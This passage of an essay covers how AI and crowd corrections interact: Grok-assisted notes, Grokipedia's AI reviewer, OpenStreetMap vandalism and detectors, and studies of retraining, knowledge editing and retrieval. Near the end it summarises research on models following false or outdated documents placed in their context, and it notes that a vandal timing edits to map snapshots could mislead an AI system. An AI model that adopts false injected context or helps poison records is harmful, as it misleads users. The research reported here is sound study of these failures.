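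The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. When a suggestion challenged a claim, the note's score rose by an average of 0.085, although this comes from only 285 revisions. Some of the overall improvement may be chance, because Grok is more likely to replace a draft that scored badly, and a draft that scored badly through bad luck tends to be followed by one that scores better.

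Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of raters. The collaborative notes had a median of five raters, even after De and colleagues combined all versions of a note, while human notes had 23. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note with five ratings would need an average of about 1.12 after the adjustments to reach helpful status, although the highest possible rating is 1. Each new version also starts without the old ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version rated the second. Still, 77% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note.

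### When an AI system makes the decision

On Grokipedia, an AI system decides which corrections to accept. Elon Musk launched this online encyclopedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that much of its text derived from Wikipedia, but that it cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Readers can't edit articles directly. Registered users propose changes, and a language model accepts or rejects each one and explains why, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026).

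Hadad and colleagues compared edits on Wikipedia and Grokipedia in the first weeks, using 845 articles that had received at least two edits on each site. Wikipedia's editors focused on people in the news, such as Dick Cheney after his death. Grokipedia's users paid more attention to Elon Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, COVID-19 and climate change. The study deliberately did not assess factual correctness, so it shows where people wanted changes, but not whether the model was right to accept or reject them.

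Research on AI judges in other settings suggests that an AI reviewer could do better than people at some checks and worse at others. Wu and colleagues' judge caught bad citations that human raters had missed. But Fan and colleagues found that four AI models rated the quality of Weibo's notes lower than people did, especially on evidence and objectivity. A reviewer with that bias would reject some well-supported corrections.

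A single reviewer also brings back the problem of the shared timetable, because one error can affect every proposal. If ten people propose the same correction on Grokipedia, the same model reviews all ten, and it may reject them all if it still has the library at its old address on Station Road. On Wikipedia, a second editor with different sources can restore a correction that the first wrongly removed.

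## Vandalism and how it is repaired

OpenStreetMap does not review edits before publishing them, so it depends on people finding bad ones afterwards. OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018) calls this "soft security" and argues that it works because well-meaning editors massively outnumber vandals. A count by Mapbox, which checks OpenStreetMap's edits before using them on its own maps, supports this. Mapbox's *Validating every change* (2018) put vandalism at 0.2% of changesets and low-quality work at 2%. But OpenStreetMap received about 30,000 changesets a day at the time, so 0.2% meant about 60 cases of vandalism daily.

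### Why people damage a map

*Defacing the map* (Ballatore, 2014) defines map vandalism as intentionally making a map less useful to most of its users. Ballatore studied incidents that contributors had reported on OpenStreetMap and Wikimapia and sorted them into six types, mainly by motive.

Three of the types are forms of amusement or self-expression. Play vandals are bored, or frustrated with the editing software, and delete a river or drag points around to see what happens. Fantasy vandals invent places, such as "West Harrisburg", a town one contributor drew in Illinois, or rename real ones. One Wikimapia user renamed London and Paris after his small home town. Artistic vandals draw pictures with the mapping tools, and Wikimapia's users liked some of these enough to set aside a patch of the Atlantic for them.

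Ideological vandalism often follows a conflict. In July 2012, a group of Wikimapia users repeatedly removed military sites in Syria, and someone renamed the Assad family's home village "home to monkeys".

The last two types concern money. Spammers attach advertisements to places, sometimes subtly, as when they tag a nightclub as a tourist attraction. Industrial vandalism is sabotage by a competitor or a disgruntled employee, and Ballatore considers it the least likely type. In 2012 leading members of OpenStreetMap reported vandalism from Google's network, but low-ranking contractors seem to have done it on their own initiative.

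Honest mistakes are not one of the six types because they lack intent, but the record of an edit doesn't show why someone made it. A beginner may delete a street, thinking the editing software is showing a private copy of the map, and a vandal may delete the same street for fun, and the two records would look the same. Mistakes also seem to be more common than vandalism. For every million changes, Mapbox counted 570 incorrect labels and 300 editing failures, such as points dragged out of place, compared with 160 cases of spam, 100 harmful deletions, 50 obscene labels and 20 pieces of graffiti. Some of the incorrect labels may have been deliberate.

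Asking contributors about suspicious edits helps only sometimes. Neis (2017), in *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, queried 283 odd-looking changesets in January and February 2017 and classed 45% of them as related to vandalism. Only 20 replies came from the people who had made the edits. Most were friendly, and a common answer was that the contributor hadn't known the changes would go into the live database. Vandals have less reason to reply, so these answers don't reveal much about the contributors who stayed silent.

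### False parks and false beaches

Pokémon GO, a phone game launched in July 2016, gave people a new reason to falsify OpenStreetMap. Players walk around to catch virtual creatures, and the game's developer, Niantic, uses OpenStreetMap data to help decide where the creatures appear. They tend to appear in parks and along footpaths, and not on school grounds. Players who falsify the map do it for personal gain but not for money, so their motive doesn't fit neatly into a 2014 list of types of vandalism.

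*Pokemon GO Mappers* (WoodWoseWulf, 2019), a guide for other contributors, describes a typical first edit as a park drawn over the player's own house or neighbourhood, often with a scribble of footpaths. Some players also add areas that block creatures, to spite their rivals, but many others map real streets and paths that were missing. WoodWoseWulf started by adding a cemetery, hoping to attract ghost Pokémon, and later removed other players' vandalism almost daily.

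*Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games* (Juhász, Novack and colleagues, 2020) examines how contributors dealt with the false edits. An earlier conference talk, *Exploring the Effects of Pokémon Go Vandalism on OpenStreetMap* (Juhász, Hochmair and colleagues, 2019), explains the method and gives detailed figures. The researchers searched changeset comments for "Pokémon" together with "revert", "remove" or "delete". They traced each repair to the edit it undid, using either a changeset number in the comment or the history of the affected objects.

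The 676 vandals identified had accounts with a median age of 35 minutes, while the 148 people who repaired the damage had accounts with a median age of 4.8 years. Contributors fixed about two thirds of the false edits within a day, and the median repair took 8.5 hours. The mean was about 19 days because a few edits lasted much longer, including one that lasted about two years.

These repair times are probably underestimates. A false edit enters the data only after somebody has repaired it and mentioned the game, so a fake park still on the map doesn't count. This may also partly explain why contributors appeared to get faster over time. An edit made a month before the researchers collected their data could appear only if somebody had fixed it within that month, while an edit from 2016 could have been fixed years later and still appear.

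The article describes vandalism as brief, sporadic activity by individuals, and repair as the persistent work of a dedicated group. In the discussion under *Pokemon GO Mappers*, one volunteer reports keeping a spreadsheet of 357 cases of invalid parks in 2019, across the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A participant in the forum thread *Cyber attacks in the OSM space* says the first line of defence against persistent vandals is a fairly small group of expert mappers with specialised tools. Repair can be slow even in places that many people pass through. *Responding to vandalism* (Erikipati, 2017) reports that a new user added a fictional lake to Central Park in New York in March 2017, and that it took two days for anyone to notice and revert it.

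Repairers can also try to win vandals over. In the Pokémon GO data, they wrote to 166 vandals, and 46 replied. Juhász and colleagues think such contact helps turn some of these players into useful mappers.

A change to Pokémon GO can prompt a new kind of false edit. In April 2024 contributors noticed two users in Italy marking nonexistent beaches. The game had recently introduced different habitats, and a creature called Wiglett appeared only on beaches, as 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Players Invent Fake Beaches on Real Maps* reported. Players found the game's beaches on golf courses and sports fields. One player accused of inventing beaches objected that a beach can be made of gravel as well as sand. The player was right about gravel, so somebody has to check each shoreline before deleting a beach from the map.

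### Mass attacks and the edit limit

One person with suitable software can do far more damage than a player who draws a park. A participant in the forum thread *The new rate limiting prevents participants to Missing Maps mapathons from saving* mentions a wave of vandalism that deleted the names of more than 400,000 objects. Damage on that scale is hard to repair even with good tools, partly because volunteers get in each other's way. After vandalism of the map in Israel that local mappers reported on 20 October 2023, a contributor to *Vandalism and blocks in Israel* had a list of 66,000 points that automated repair had "failed to revert". The contributor suspected that most had failed because somebody had already reverted them.

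The attack led OpenStreetMap to limit how fast new accounts can edit, according to *What happens when VGI is threatened* (2025). HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* gives the limit as 1,000 edits an hour on a user's first day. At that rate, one account would need 400 hours to delete 400,000 names, although an attacker can register more accounts.

The limit also affects honest beginners. Each rectangular building counts as five edits, so a newcomer can upload at most 200 an hour. The limit is high enough for somebody correcting a street name, but participants in humanitarian mapping events, who are often new and draw many buildings in one sitting, found that they couldn't save their work.

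### How detectors work

Nobody can inspect 30,000 changesets a day closely, so contributors use software to pick out suspicious ones. In 2012, Neis and colleagues published an early detector, OSMPatrol, which scores each edit using fixed rules based on the contributor's reputation, the type of object and the number of established tags. Ballatore found that OSMPatrol raised many false alarms, even about experienced users, and suggested that its rules might be too broad.

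OVID replaces the fixed rules with a neural network that learns from examples. Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, gave it three kinds of information:

- **The changeset:** how many objects it creates, changes and deletes, how large an area it covers, which editing software the contributor used, and the length of the comment.
- **The user:** the age of the account, the number of weeks in which the user has edited, and the user's past contributions.
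- **Each edit:** the type of object, its version number, how many people edited it before, how long ago it last changed, its tags, and whether its name has changed.

A changeset may contain nine harmless edits and one obscene street name, and a plain average would give the bad edit only a tenth of the weight. OVID therefore uses attention, a calculation that learns which edits matter most. It gives each edit $j$ a relevance score $s_j$, which depends on the edit, the user and the changeset as a whole, and turns the scores into weights:

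$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If the nine harmless edits score 0 and the obscene name scores 3, the name gets about 69% of the weight. OVID does this weighting several times in parallel to look for different signs of vandalism. But it ignores the individual edits in large changesets. Tempelmeier and Demidova tried cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 edits, so OVID would have to catch a single bad name in a batch of 50 from the user's record and the changeset's general features.

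To train the network, the researchers searched OpenStreetMap's history from 2014 to 2019 for repairs whose comments mentioned vandalism. If a comment gave the number of the bad changeset, they used that changeset. Otherwise, they used only cases where the repair deleted an object that a single user had edited. They then added an equal number of randomly chosen changesets as harmless examples, for a total of 18,276. The second rule favours invented objects over subtle changes to real ones. Unrepaired vandalism could also have ended up among the harmless examples, though probably not often.

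Researchers judge a detector by its precision, the share of flagged changesets that really are vandalism, and its recall, the share of all vandalism that it flags. Tempelmeier and Demidova tested OVID on part of the data from repairs, with no users in common with the training part, and on a separate set that included about 1,000 incidents that contributors had identified by hand. They compared it with several other detectors, including OSMPatrol and WDVD, a detector built for Wikidata, the volunteer-edited database of facts linked to Wikipedia:

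| Detector | Precision, repair data | Recall, repair data | Precision, hand-identified data | Recall, hand-identified data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSMPatrol | 54% | 96% | 52% | 92% |
| WDVD | 82% | 65% | 75% | 47% |
| OVID | 80% | 83% | 70% | 71% |

OSMPatrol found nearly all the vandalism because it flagged nearly everything, including about 82% of the harmless changesets in the repair data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OSMPatrol because it scores single edits, while the test counted a whole changeset as vandalism if even one edit looked suspicious. WDVD was also at a disadvantage because it could use only its features that apply to maps.

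### Rare vandalism and false alarms

Half of the changesets in both tests were vandalism, while on the real map it is about 0.2%. This makes a huge difference to precision. If a detector has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless changesets, and a share $v$ of all changesets are vandalism, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rv}{rv + f(1-v)}$$

OVID's results on the repair data imply that it flags about 20% of harmless changesets. On a day with 30,000 changesets, it would catch about 50 of the 60 cases of vandalism and raise about 6,100 false alarms. Its precision would be less than 1%, compared with 80% on the repair data.

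Tempelmeier and Demidova suggest that a stricter setting, with 97% precision and 20% recall, could block bad changesets automatically. If 0.2% of changesets are vandalism, that setting would stop about 12 cases of vandalism a day and wrongly block about 185 harmless changesets. These figures are rough because Mapbox may have defined vandalism differently, but they are a good reason to have people check flagged changesets.

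OpenStreetMap's contributors do much of this checking with OSMCha, a tool that flags changesets according to about 60 rules. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha* (Seto, 2026) covers all 740,038 changesets in Japan from 2022 to 2025. OSMCha flagged 34% of them, far more than could plausibly be vandalism. The share fell from 40.7% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, but Seto attributes most of the drop to changes in the rules. Two rules that had produced about 20,000 flags a year stopped producing any.

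### Suspicion of newcomers

The most common reason for a flag in Japan was that the contributor was new, at about 24% of recorded reasons. The rule covers anyone with fewer than five edits or fewer than five days of mapping. It has some basis, since Mapbox found that 30% of new users made a mistake in their first ten edits. But after the Noto Peninsula earthquake in January 2024, more than 7,000 changesets got the same flag while new volunteers were helping to map the disaster area.

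OVID also relies on the user's record. Without that record, its precision on the repair data fell from 80% to 67%, although recall rose slightly. On the hand-identified data, precision fell from 70% to 54%. A detector that ignores who made an edit therefore treats newcomers more equally but wrongly flags more edits overall.

Suppose the resident who wants to change Station Road to Jubilee Road has just opened an account. The changeset renames an established street and comes from a new user, probably using the simplest editing software. A vandal's changeset could look exactly the same. If a reviewer reverts it because of the flag, the map keeps the wrong name, and the resident may not try again.

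Wikipedia's detectors have more text to work with, and they check features such as vulgar words, unusual patterns of characters, the proportion of capital letters and whether the new words fit the article's subject. Ballatore notes that researchers began with fixed rules but found machine learning more effective, and that they have held competitions since 2010 on a shared collection of labelled edits. Much of this doesn't work for a map, where an edit may be a single tag. Wikidata lies somewhere in between, and the detector WDVD combines text features, such as the ratio of capital letters in comments, with the user's record.

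Most of these detectors also use the contributor's reputation, so they can share the bias against newcomers. In 2019 Stefan Heindorf and colleagues, who had built WDVD, found that it gave harmless edits by unregistered and new users much higher vandalism scores than harmless edits by established users. They built another model that avoided the main sources of this bias. It cut the ratio between the two groups' scores from about 311 to about 12 but was somewhat less accurate.

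Removing the software might not be fairer, because human reviewers also judge people by their accounts. Nathan TeBlunthuis, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Halfaker studied the flags that Wikipedia shows its reviewers. They reported in 2021 that flagged edits were more likely to be reverted, especially when they came from established editors. The flags seem to have drawn attention to damage that reviewers would otherwise have overlooked because they trusted the editor.

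### When a copy outlives the repair

On 10 August 2018 an OpenStreetMap user renamed New York "Jewtropolis" and gave several of the city's landmarks names taken from neo-Nazi memes. Contributors reverted the edits within two hours and blocked the user. On 30 August the label appeared in Snapchat, Foursquare and the Citi Bike app, which all used Mapbox maps.

Mapbox's software screened changes from OpenStreetMap and other sources, and people reviewed them before they went live. Villarreal (2018), in *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*, reports that the vandal attempted more than 80 changes and that the software quarantined all of them. But a human reviewer approved the new name for New York by mistake. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) says the edit was flagged on 16 August, six days after it was made. By then OpenStreetMap had the right name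 again, so comparing the flagged label with the current map would have exposed the problem.

*Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Gundersen's account for Mapbox, explains why the label got through. The software marked the change as significant because it affected a major place, but did not treat the word "Jew" as an additional risk, since the word is common in legitimate names. One reviewer's approval was then enough to publish the change. Mapbox fixed its map 57 minutes after a customer reported the label. By then the label had been live for about four hours, and phones that had stored the map could keep showing it for longer.

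Each day, Mapbox was reviewing about 70,000 changes and blocking about 50 incidents of vandalism. If reviewers wrongly approved 1% of those incidents, one would reach the public every two days. Mapbox promised redundant reviews, so that one reviewer's mistake would no longer be enough to publish a bad label. The OpenStreetMap Foundation discussed how to tell companies about important reverts. One suggestion was a public list, but members worried that it would give vandals something to aim for.

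Even without a reviewer's mistake, a company can copy the map at the wrong moment. Suppose it takes a copy every 30 days, at a time unrelated to any vandalism, and a false edit survives for 12 hours. The chance that the copy contains the edit is

$$\frac{12}{30 \times 24} = \frac{1}{60}$$

If the copy does contain the false edit, users see it for 30 days, 60 times as long as it lasted on OpenStreetMap. The average exposure is still 12 hours, because the edit has only a 1 in 60 chance of being copied. That chance is higher if the vandal knows when the company takes its copies, as somebody trying to mislead an AI system might.

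The 1 in 60 chance applies to each false edit separately. With 60 cases of vandalism a day, each lasting 12 hours, about 30 are on the map at any moment, so a copy of the whole map will almost certainly include some.

False edits that last a long time cause most of the damage. If every false Pokémon GO edit had lasted 8.5 hours, the median in Juhász and colleagues' data, 1,000 of them would appear in monthly copies about 12 times in total. With the actual mean of 19 days, they would appear about 630 times, because the few that last for months appear in one copy after another. Finding the oldest false edits would therefore protect users of copies much more than cutting the typical repair time from eight hours to four.

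Many companies copy the map less often than once a month. WoodWoseWulf worked out that in November 2017 one feature of Pokémon GO was using map data from July or August 2016. In March 2019 Niantic updated another part of the game with data in which somebody had tagged Youngstown State University in Ohio as a school. The game keeps creatures away from schools, so they disappeared from the campus until Niantic made a local fix in September 2020. Correcting the tag on OpenStreetMap would not have brought them back any sooner. According to the volunteer who kept the spreadsheet of false parks, the long gaps seem to have discouraged cheating, since a player who invents a park may have to wait a year or more for any Pokémon to appear in it.

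## How corrected records change what a model says

Suppose the resident's edit has survived and OpenStreetMap now has Jubilee Road. If an AI system still answers "Station Road", its developer can fix the answer by retraining, knowledge editing or retrieval.

| | Retraining | Knowledge editing | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Gather newer text and train the model on it | Calculate a change to a few blocks of weights | Update a copy of the record, find the right entry and give it to the model |
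| Delay | Usually months | Short, once somebody has noticed the error | Until the next refresh of the copy |
| Cost | Highest | Low for each fact | Some extra time on every question |
| Undoing one fact | Needs more training | Hard without a log of edits | Change the entry back |
| Typical failure | Old text outweighs the correction | Related facts stay the same, or unrelated ones change | The entry is missing, outdated or hard to find |

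Most experiments on changing weights use open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, because outsiders can't alter the models behind the leading chatbots.

### Retraining on newer text

To retrain a model, a developer collects fresh web pages and a new copy of Wikipedia, removes duplicates and low-quality text, and trains and tests the new version. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) treats five months as a typical gap between versions. A correction made just too late for one version may not be included until the next, about five months later.

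A model may still repeat the old fact even when its training data includes the correction. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which versions various models predicted best. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted versions from 2019. New web crawls still pick up many old pages, and other sites keep copies of Wikipedia articles that nobody updates. One version of the Falcon model learned Wikipedia text from such copies even though its developers had excluded wikipedia.org. Software for removing duplicates also tends to keep both versions of an article when they differ by a few words.

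Models trained on a dataset called the Pile matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which the dataset repeated three times. Repeating a corrected source may therefore help it outweigh old copies, though the comparison doesn't establish that repetition caused the match.

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often continue training an existing one. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this with six models, using educational web pages from after each model's original cutoff. They used a single machine with eight high-end processors. Average scores on 13 general tests hardly changed, and five of the six models got better at answering questions about events after the cutoff.

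Many individual answers changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about those events, the best learner, OLMo2-7B, went from wrong to right on 25.3% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16.0% and 14.2%. Some of this is probably luck, since a model that guesses will often switch between true and false. But a developer who retrains a model to fix one street name can't assume that its other correct answers will stay correct.

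Training can also focus on what has changed. *When to Review* (2026) compared English Wikipedia in November 2023 and January 2024 and trained a model on the sentences that editors had added or altered. This method uses crowd corrections directly as training material, but it would also include any vandalism in the January copy.

Teaching a model single facts in turn works poorly unless the developer varies the examples. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught twenty invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another. When they repeated the same statement for each fact, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46%. They then taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and varied the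 method for each part:

| | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact taught by repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact taught with varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages show how often the model answered correctly about the first fact. They depend almost entirely on how the researchers taught the later facts, so a model could still lose a carefully taught correction to the library's address if the developer taught the next ten corrections badly.

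### How a knowledge edit works

Knowledge editing updates a model with a calculation instead of a training run. Part of a language model works roughly like a lookup table. A grid of weights, called a matrix, takes in a list of numbers that represents the subject, such as the library, and produces another list that makes some answers more likely. Researchers call the first list the key, $k$, and the second the value, $v$.

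Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the steps that a popular family of methods shares. The editor finds a matrix $W_0$ that strongly affects the answer, then searches for a new value $v^*$ that would make "Jubilee Road" the likely answer. The last step is to find a change $\Delta$ that produces this value while disturbing other facts as little as possible. If $K_0$ holds the keys of facts to protect and $V_0$ holds their values, the editor minimises

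$$\|(W_0 + \Delta)k - v^*\|^2 + \|(W_0 + \Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the edited matrix is from giving the new answer, and the second measures how much the protected facts have changed. When the two terms count equally, the solution is

$$\Delta = r\,k^\top\left(kk^\top + K_0K_0^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad r = v^* - W_0k$$

Here $r$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now. The rest of the formula directs the change towards the library's key and away from the keys of protected facts.

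Real keys and values contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation also works with two-number keys and one-number values. Let $W_0$ be (2, 1) and the library's key (1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a value of 2. Suppose "Jubilee Road" needs a value of 5. Adding (3, 0) to the matrix would achieve that, but it would also affect a fact with the key (0.6, 0.8), whose value would rise from 2 to 3.8. If the editor protects that fact, the formula adds (3, −2.25) instead:

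| Key | Value before | After adding (3, 0) | After adding (3, −2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the library | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.6, 0.8), protected | 2 | 3.8 | 2 |
| (0, 1), not protected | 1 | 1 | −1.25 |

The better edit preserves the protected fact but changes the unprotected one. With only two numbers per key, any edit that changes the library's value must also change at least one of the other two. Real matrices have many more numbers per key, but they also have far more facts to protect.

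### Facts that should change together

If the library's address changes, the answer to which road leads there should change too, but its opening hours should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these related changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, when Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence also changed.

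Cohen and colleagues tested whether an edited model drew logical conclusions from the new fact, combined it with other facts in two ways, and applied it when a question used another name for the subject. They also checked that the model kept other valid answers, such as a person's existing siblings after an edit added one, and left unrelated facts about the subject unchanged. They counted only edits that had worked and follow-up questions that relied on facts the model had known before the edit.

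Average accuracy was only between 38% and 66%. Easy tests of whether the models recognised the subject under another name raised these averages, because the models nearly always passed them. On GPT-2, the three editing methods got 26.5% to 39.1% of the logical conclusions right and preserved only 34.4% to 39.1% of the unrelated facts about the subject.

Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. Without changing the weights, they began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This beat ROME, a leading editing method, by more than 10 percentage points on one model and by 29 on another. Those models are old, but O'Neill and colleagues found a similar advantage in 2026. With the fact in the prompt, Qwen3-4B answered 91% of questions correctly under lenient grading. Models can evidently reason better from a fact in the prompt than from one edited into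 their weights.

Tests of the edited fact itself can overstate how well an edit worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that some tests feed the model the correct answer piece by piece while it responds, so one mistake can't lead to another. When the researchers let models write their answers unaided, every editing method did worse.

### Keeping up with Wikidata

A developer who edited a model to keep it in line with a shared record would need to make many edits. Thede and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiBigEdit, by comparing successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turning the changes into 506,035 questions with answers. At first, the five open models they tested got about 82% of these questions wrong. Many of the questions are about recent events, but others are about old facts that volunteers had only just added or changed.

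ROME and a similar method, MEMIT, ruined the model within a few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps its changes in a separate copy of some weights, avoided this, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen back to its starting level. Ordinary further training did better, especially when the researchers blended the new weights with the old ones after each batch, but retrieval did best by a wide margin.

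Newer editing methods keep working through many more edits. Liu and colleagues show why the older ones fail. MEMIT doesn't account for previous edits, so the total change to the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit does account for them, which slows the growth, but it still failed after about 2,000 edits in the researchers' tests. Their own method keeps running totals, so the weights after each edit are the same as if it had calculated all the edits so far together. This keeps the total change below a fixed limit.

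After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, this method still produced the new answer 91.3% of the time on one common test, but only 49.0% of the time when the questions were reworded. Its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 8.8%, and was already low, at 11.3%, after 1,000 edits. The results depend heavily on the test. On another set of questions, the method gave the new answer to reworded questions 84.5% of the time, though its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was still low, at 37.2%. The model's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000.

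*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describe methods that remain stable for 20,000 edits. That is a large improvement, but 20,000 edits is only about 4% of the changes in WikiBigEdit, which covers five months of one record.

### Looking the fact up

A model that retrieves facts from an outside database needs no new training when the record changes. *KARLA* (2026) tested this by swapping the database for one with deliberately altered facts. Accuracy on the altered facts reached 96.1% immediately, while models that learned them through training needed hundreds of steps.

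Thede and colleagues stored the WikiBigEdit questions and answers and let the models look them up. Accuracy was nearly perfect when a test question matched a stored one, 78.64% when they reworded it, and 66.16% when they rewrote it in the style of a character such as a pirate. The lookups at most doubled the time per answer. Some newer methods that their developers call editing also rely on lookups. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes one that retrieves stored edits when they are relevant to a question.

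Questions that need two facts were much harder. To answer "Who made the product that podcasts are named after?", for example, a system needs one entry linking the podcast to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple. The search found both entries for only 10% of such questions, partly because the questions don't name the linking item, in this case the iPod. Even with both entries, the models often failed to combine them. The models were small, and the search was simple and ran only once. A system that can search again after reading the first entry should do better.

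### When the record and the model disagree

A sentence placed before a question can override the answer a model learned in training, even when the sentence is false. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this with 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, and put a sentence with a false answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Models would presumably follow a correct sentence about as often, so a correction has to be checked before a model is given it.

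The models complied less often after they had already given their own answer, with Claude's rate falling to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. All five models in the study were less likely to abandon well-known facts than obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick abandoned 84.6% of its answers about the most obscure subjects, compared with 53.8% about the most famous. Most crowd corrections concern obscure things like the address of a local library, so a model's memory will seldom seriously interfere with them.

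Real documents are harder for models to use than one clear sentence. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested models on documents that exist in several versions. Giving a model the correct document repaired its answer in 37.0% of cases, failed to repair it in 29.2%, and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 5.5%. Some of the errors occurred because models used a value from memory instead of the one in the document.

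An outdated record can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without the record. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They gave each model a document containing the old answer and counted how often its answer changed from correct to incorrect. They call this poisoning, although nobody writes such documents to mislead, as the term usually implies.

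In one comparison, an outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The models followed current documents 97% to 100% of the time, so their problem was recognizing which documents still applied.

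Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same advice with two different current dates, one before the rule behind it changed and one after, and the answers hardly differed. But when the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A map entry that records when "Station Road" stopped being the street's name would therefore be more useful to an AI system than one that shows only the date of its last edit.

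A search tool can also favour newer documents. This reduced the harm from outdated ones by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could cause the tool to return outdated advice.

### Making records easier for AI systems to use

Wikidata has long been open to anyone, but searching it can require knowing its query language and the codes for people, places and relationships. In September 2024, Wikimedia Deutschland, the association that oversees Wikidata, began working with the companies Jina AI and DataStax on an easier way to search it. The project turns entries into vectors, which are lists of numbers that software can compare for similarity of meaning. A search for "place to borrow books" can then find libraries even if the entry never uses those words.

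The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) reports that the project had converted about 30 million entries, roughly a quarter of the Wikidata total of 119 million given in heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*. The project also offers a connection through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. According to Saadé (2025), who manages the project, a model can use this connection to search for entries, explore how they relate and run queries, which makes it less likely to invent codes. A query to the live database can return a correction soon after a volunteer makes it, but a vector made from the old entry stays out of date until somebody recalculates it.

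Overture Maps has to keep track of each street across the sources it merges. Its *How do you trust open map data in an agentic AI world?* (2026) describes a system that gives each building, road or place a permanent identifier. If Station Road is renamed Jubilee Road but keeps its identifier, a company with an old copy of the data can match the two names instead of treating them as two streets.

Overture also aims to attach source information to every record. A dataset often comes with a single note about its origin, which is lost when an AI system mixes a few of its records with others. A note on each record could show whether a person surveyed a building on the ground or software traced it from an image, and which licence applies. This would help people trace a wrong answer back to a record they can correct. The note can't show whether the record is right, because a careful surveyor's record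 and a careless one's would have the same kind of note.

### Which countries models know less about

None of these tools can supply a fact that nobody has recorded, and models seem to be less accurate about parts of the world with fewer records. In 2024 Mazda Moayeri and colleagues built WorldBench, which tests models on World Bank statistics about individual countries. *BRoverbs* (2025) reports that error rates were notably higher for poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa.

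Later tests found similar gaps with other kinds of question. *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and models did better on regions with higher national income, human development and years of schooling. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) used 600 statements from six regions, and every model judged statements from richer regions more accurately. In the newest test, *ListQA* (2026), models were worst on Africa and Asia. North America accounts for 78% of its questions, so the overall score barely reflects the weakest regions.

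The usual explanation is a shortage of training text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) calls the gaps "likely related" to how little text about such regions the models learn from. It cites an audit of text, video and speech datasets that found that, on average, less than 0.2% of the material came from South America. Thede and colleagues found that models did worse on facts involving names that appeared less often in a large sample of training text.

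But the *ListQA* results don't fully fit this explanation, because South America was among the continents where models did best. Text about a continent can come from elsewhere, which may explain some of the mismatch. The questions about South America may also have been unusually easy.

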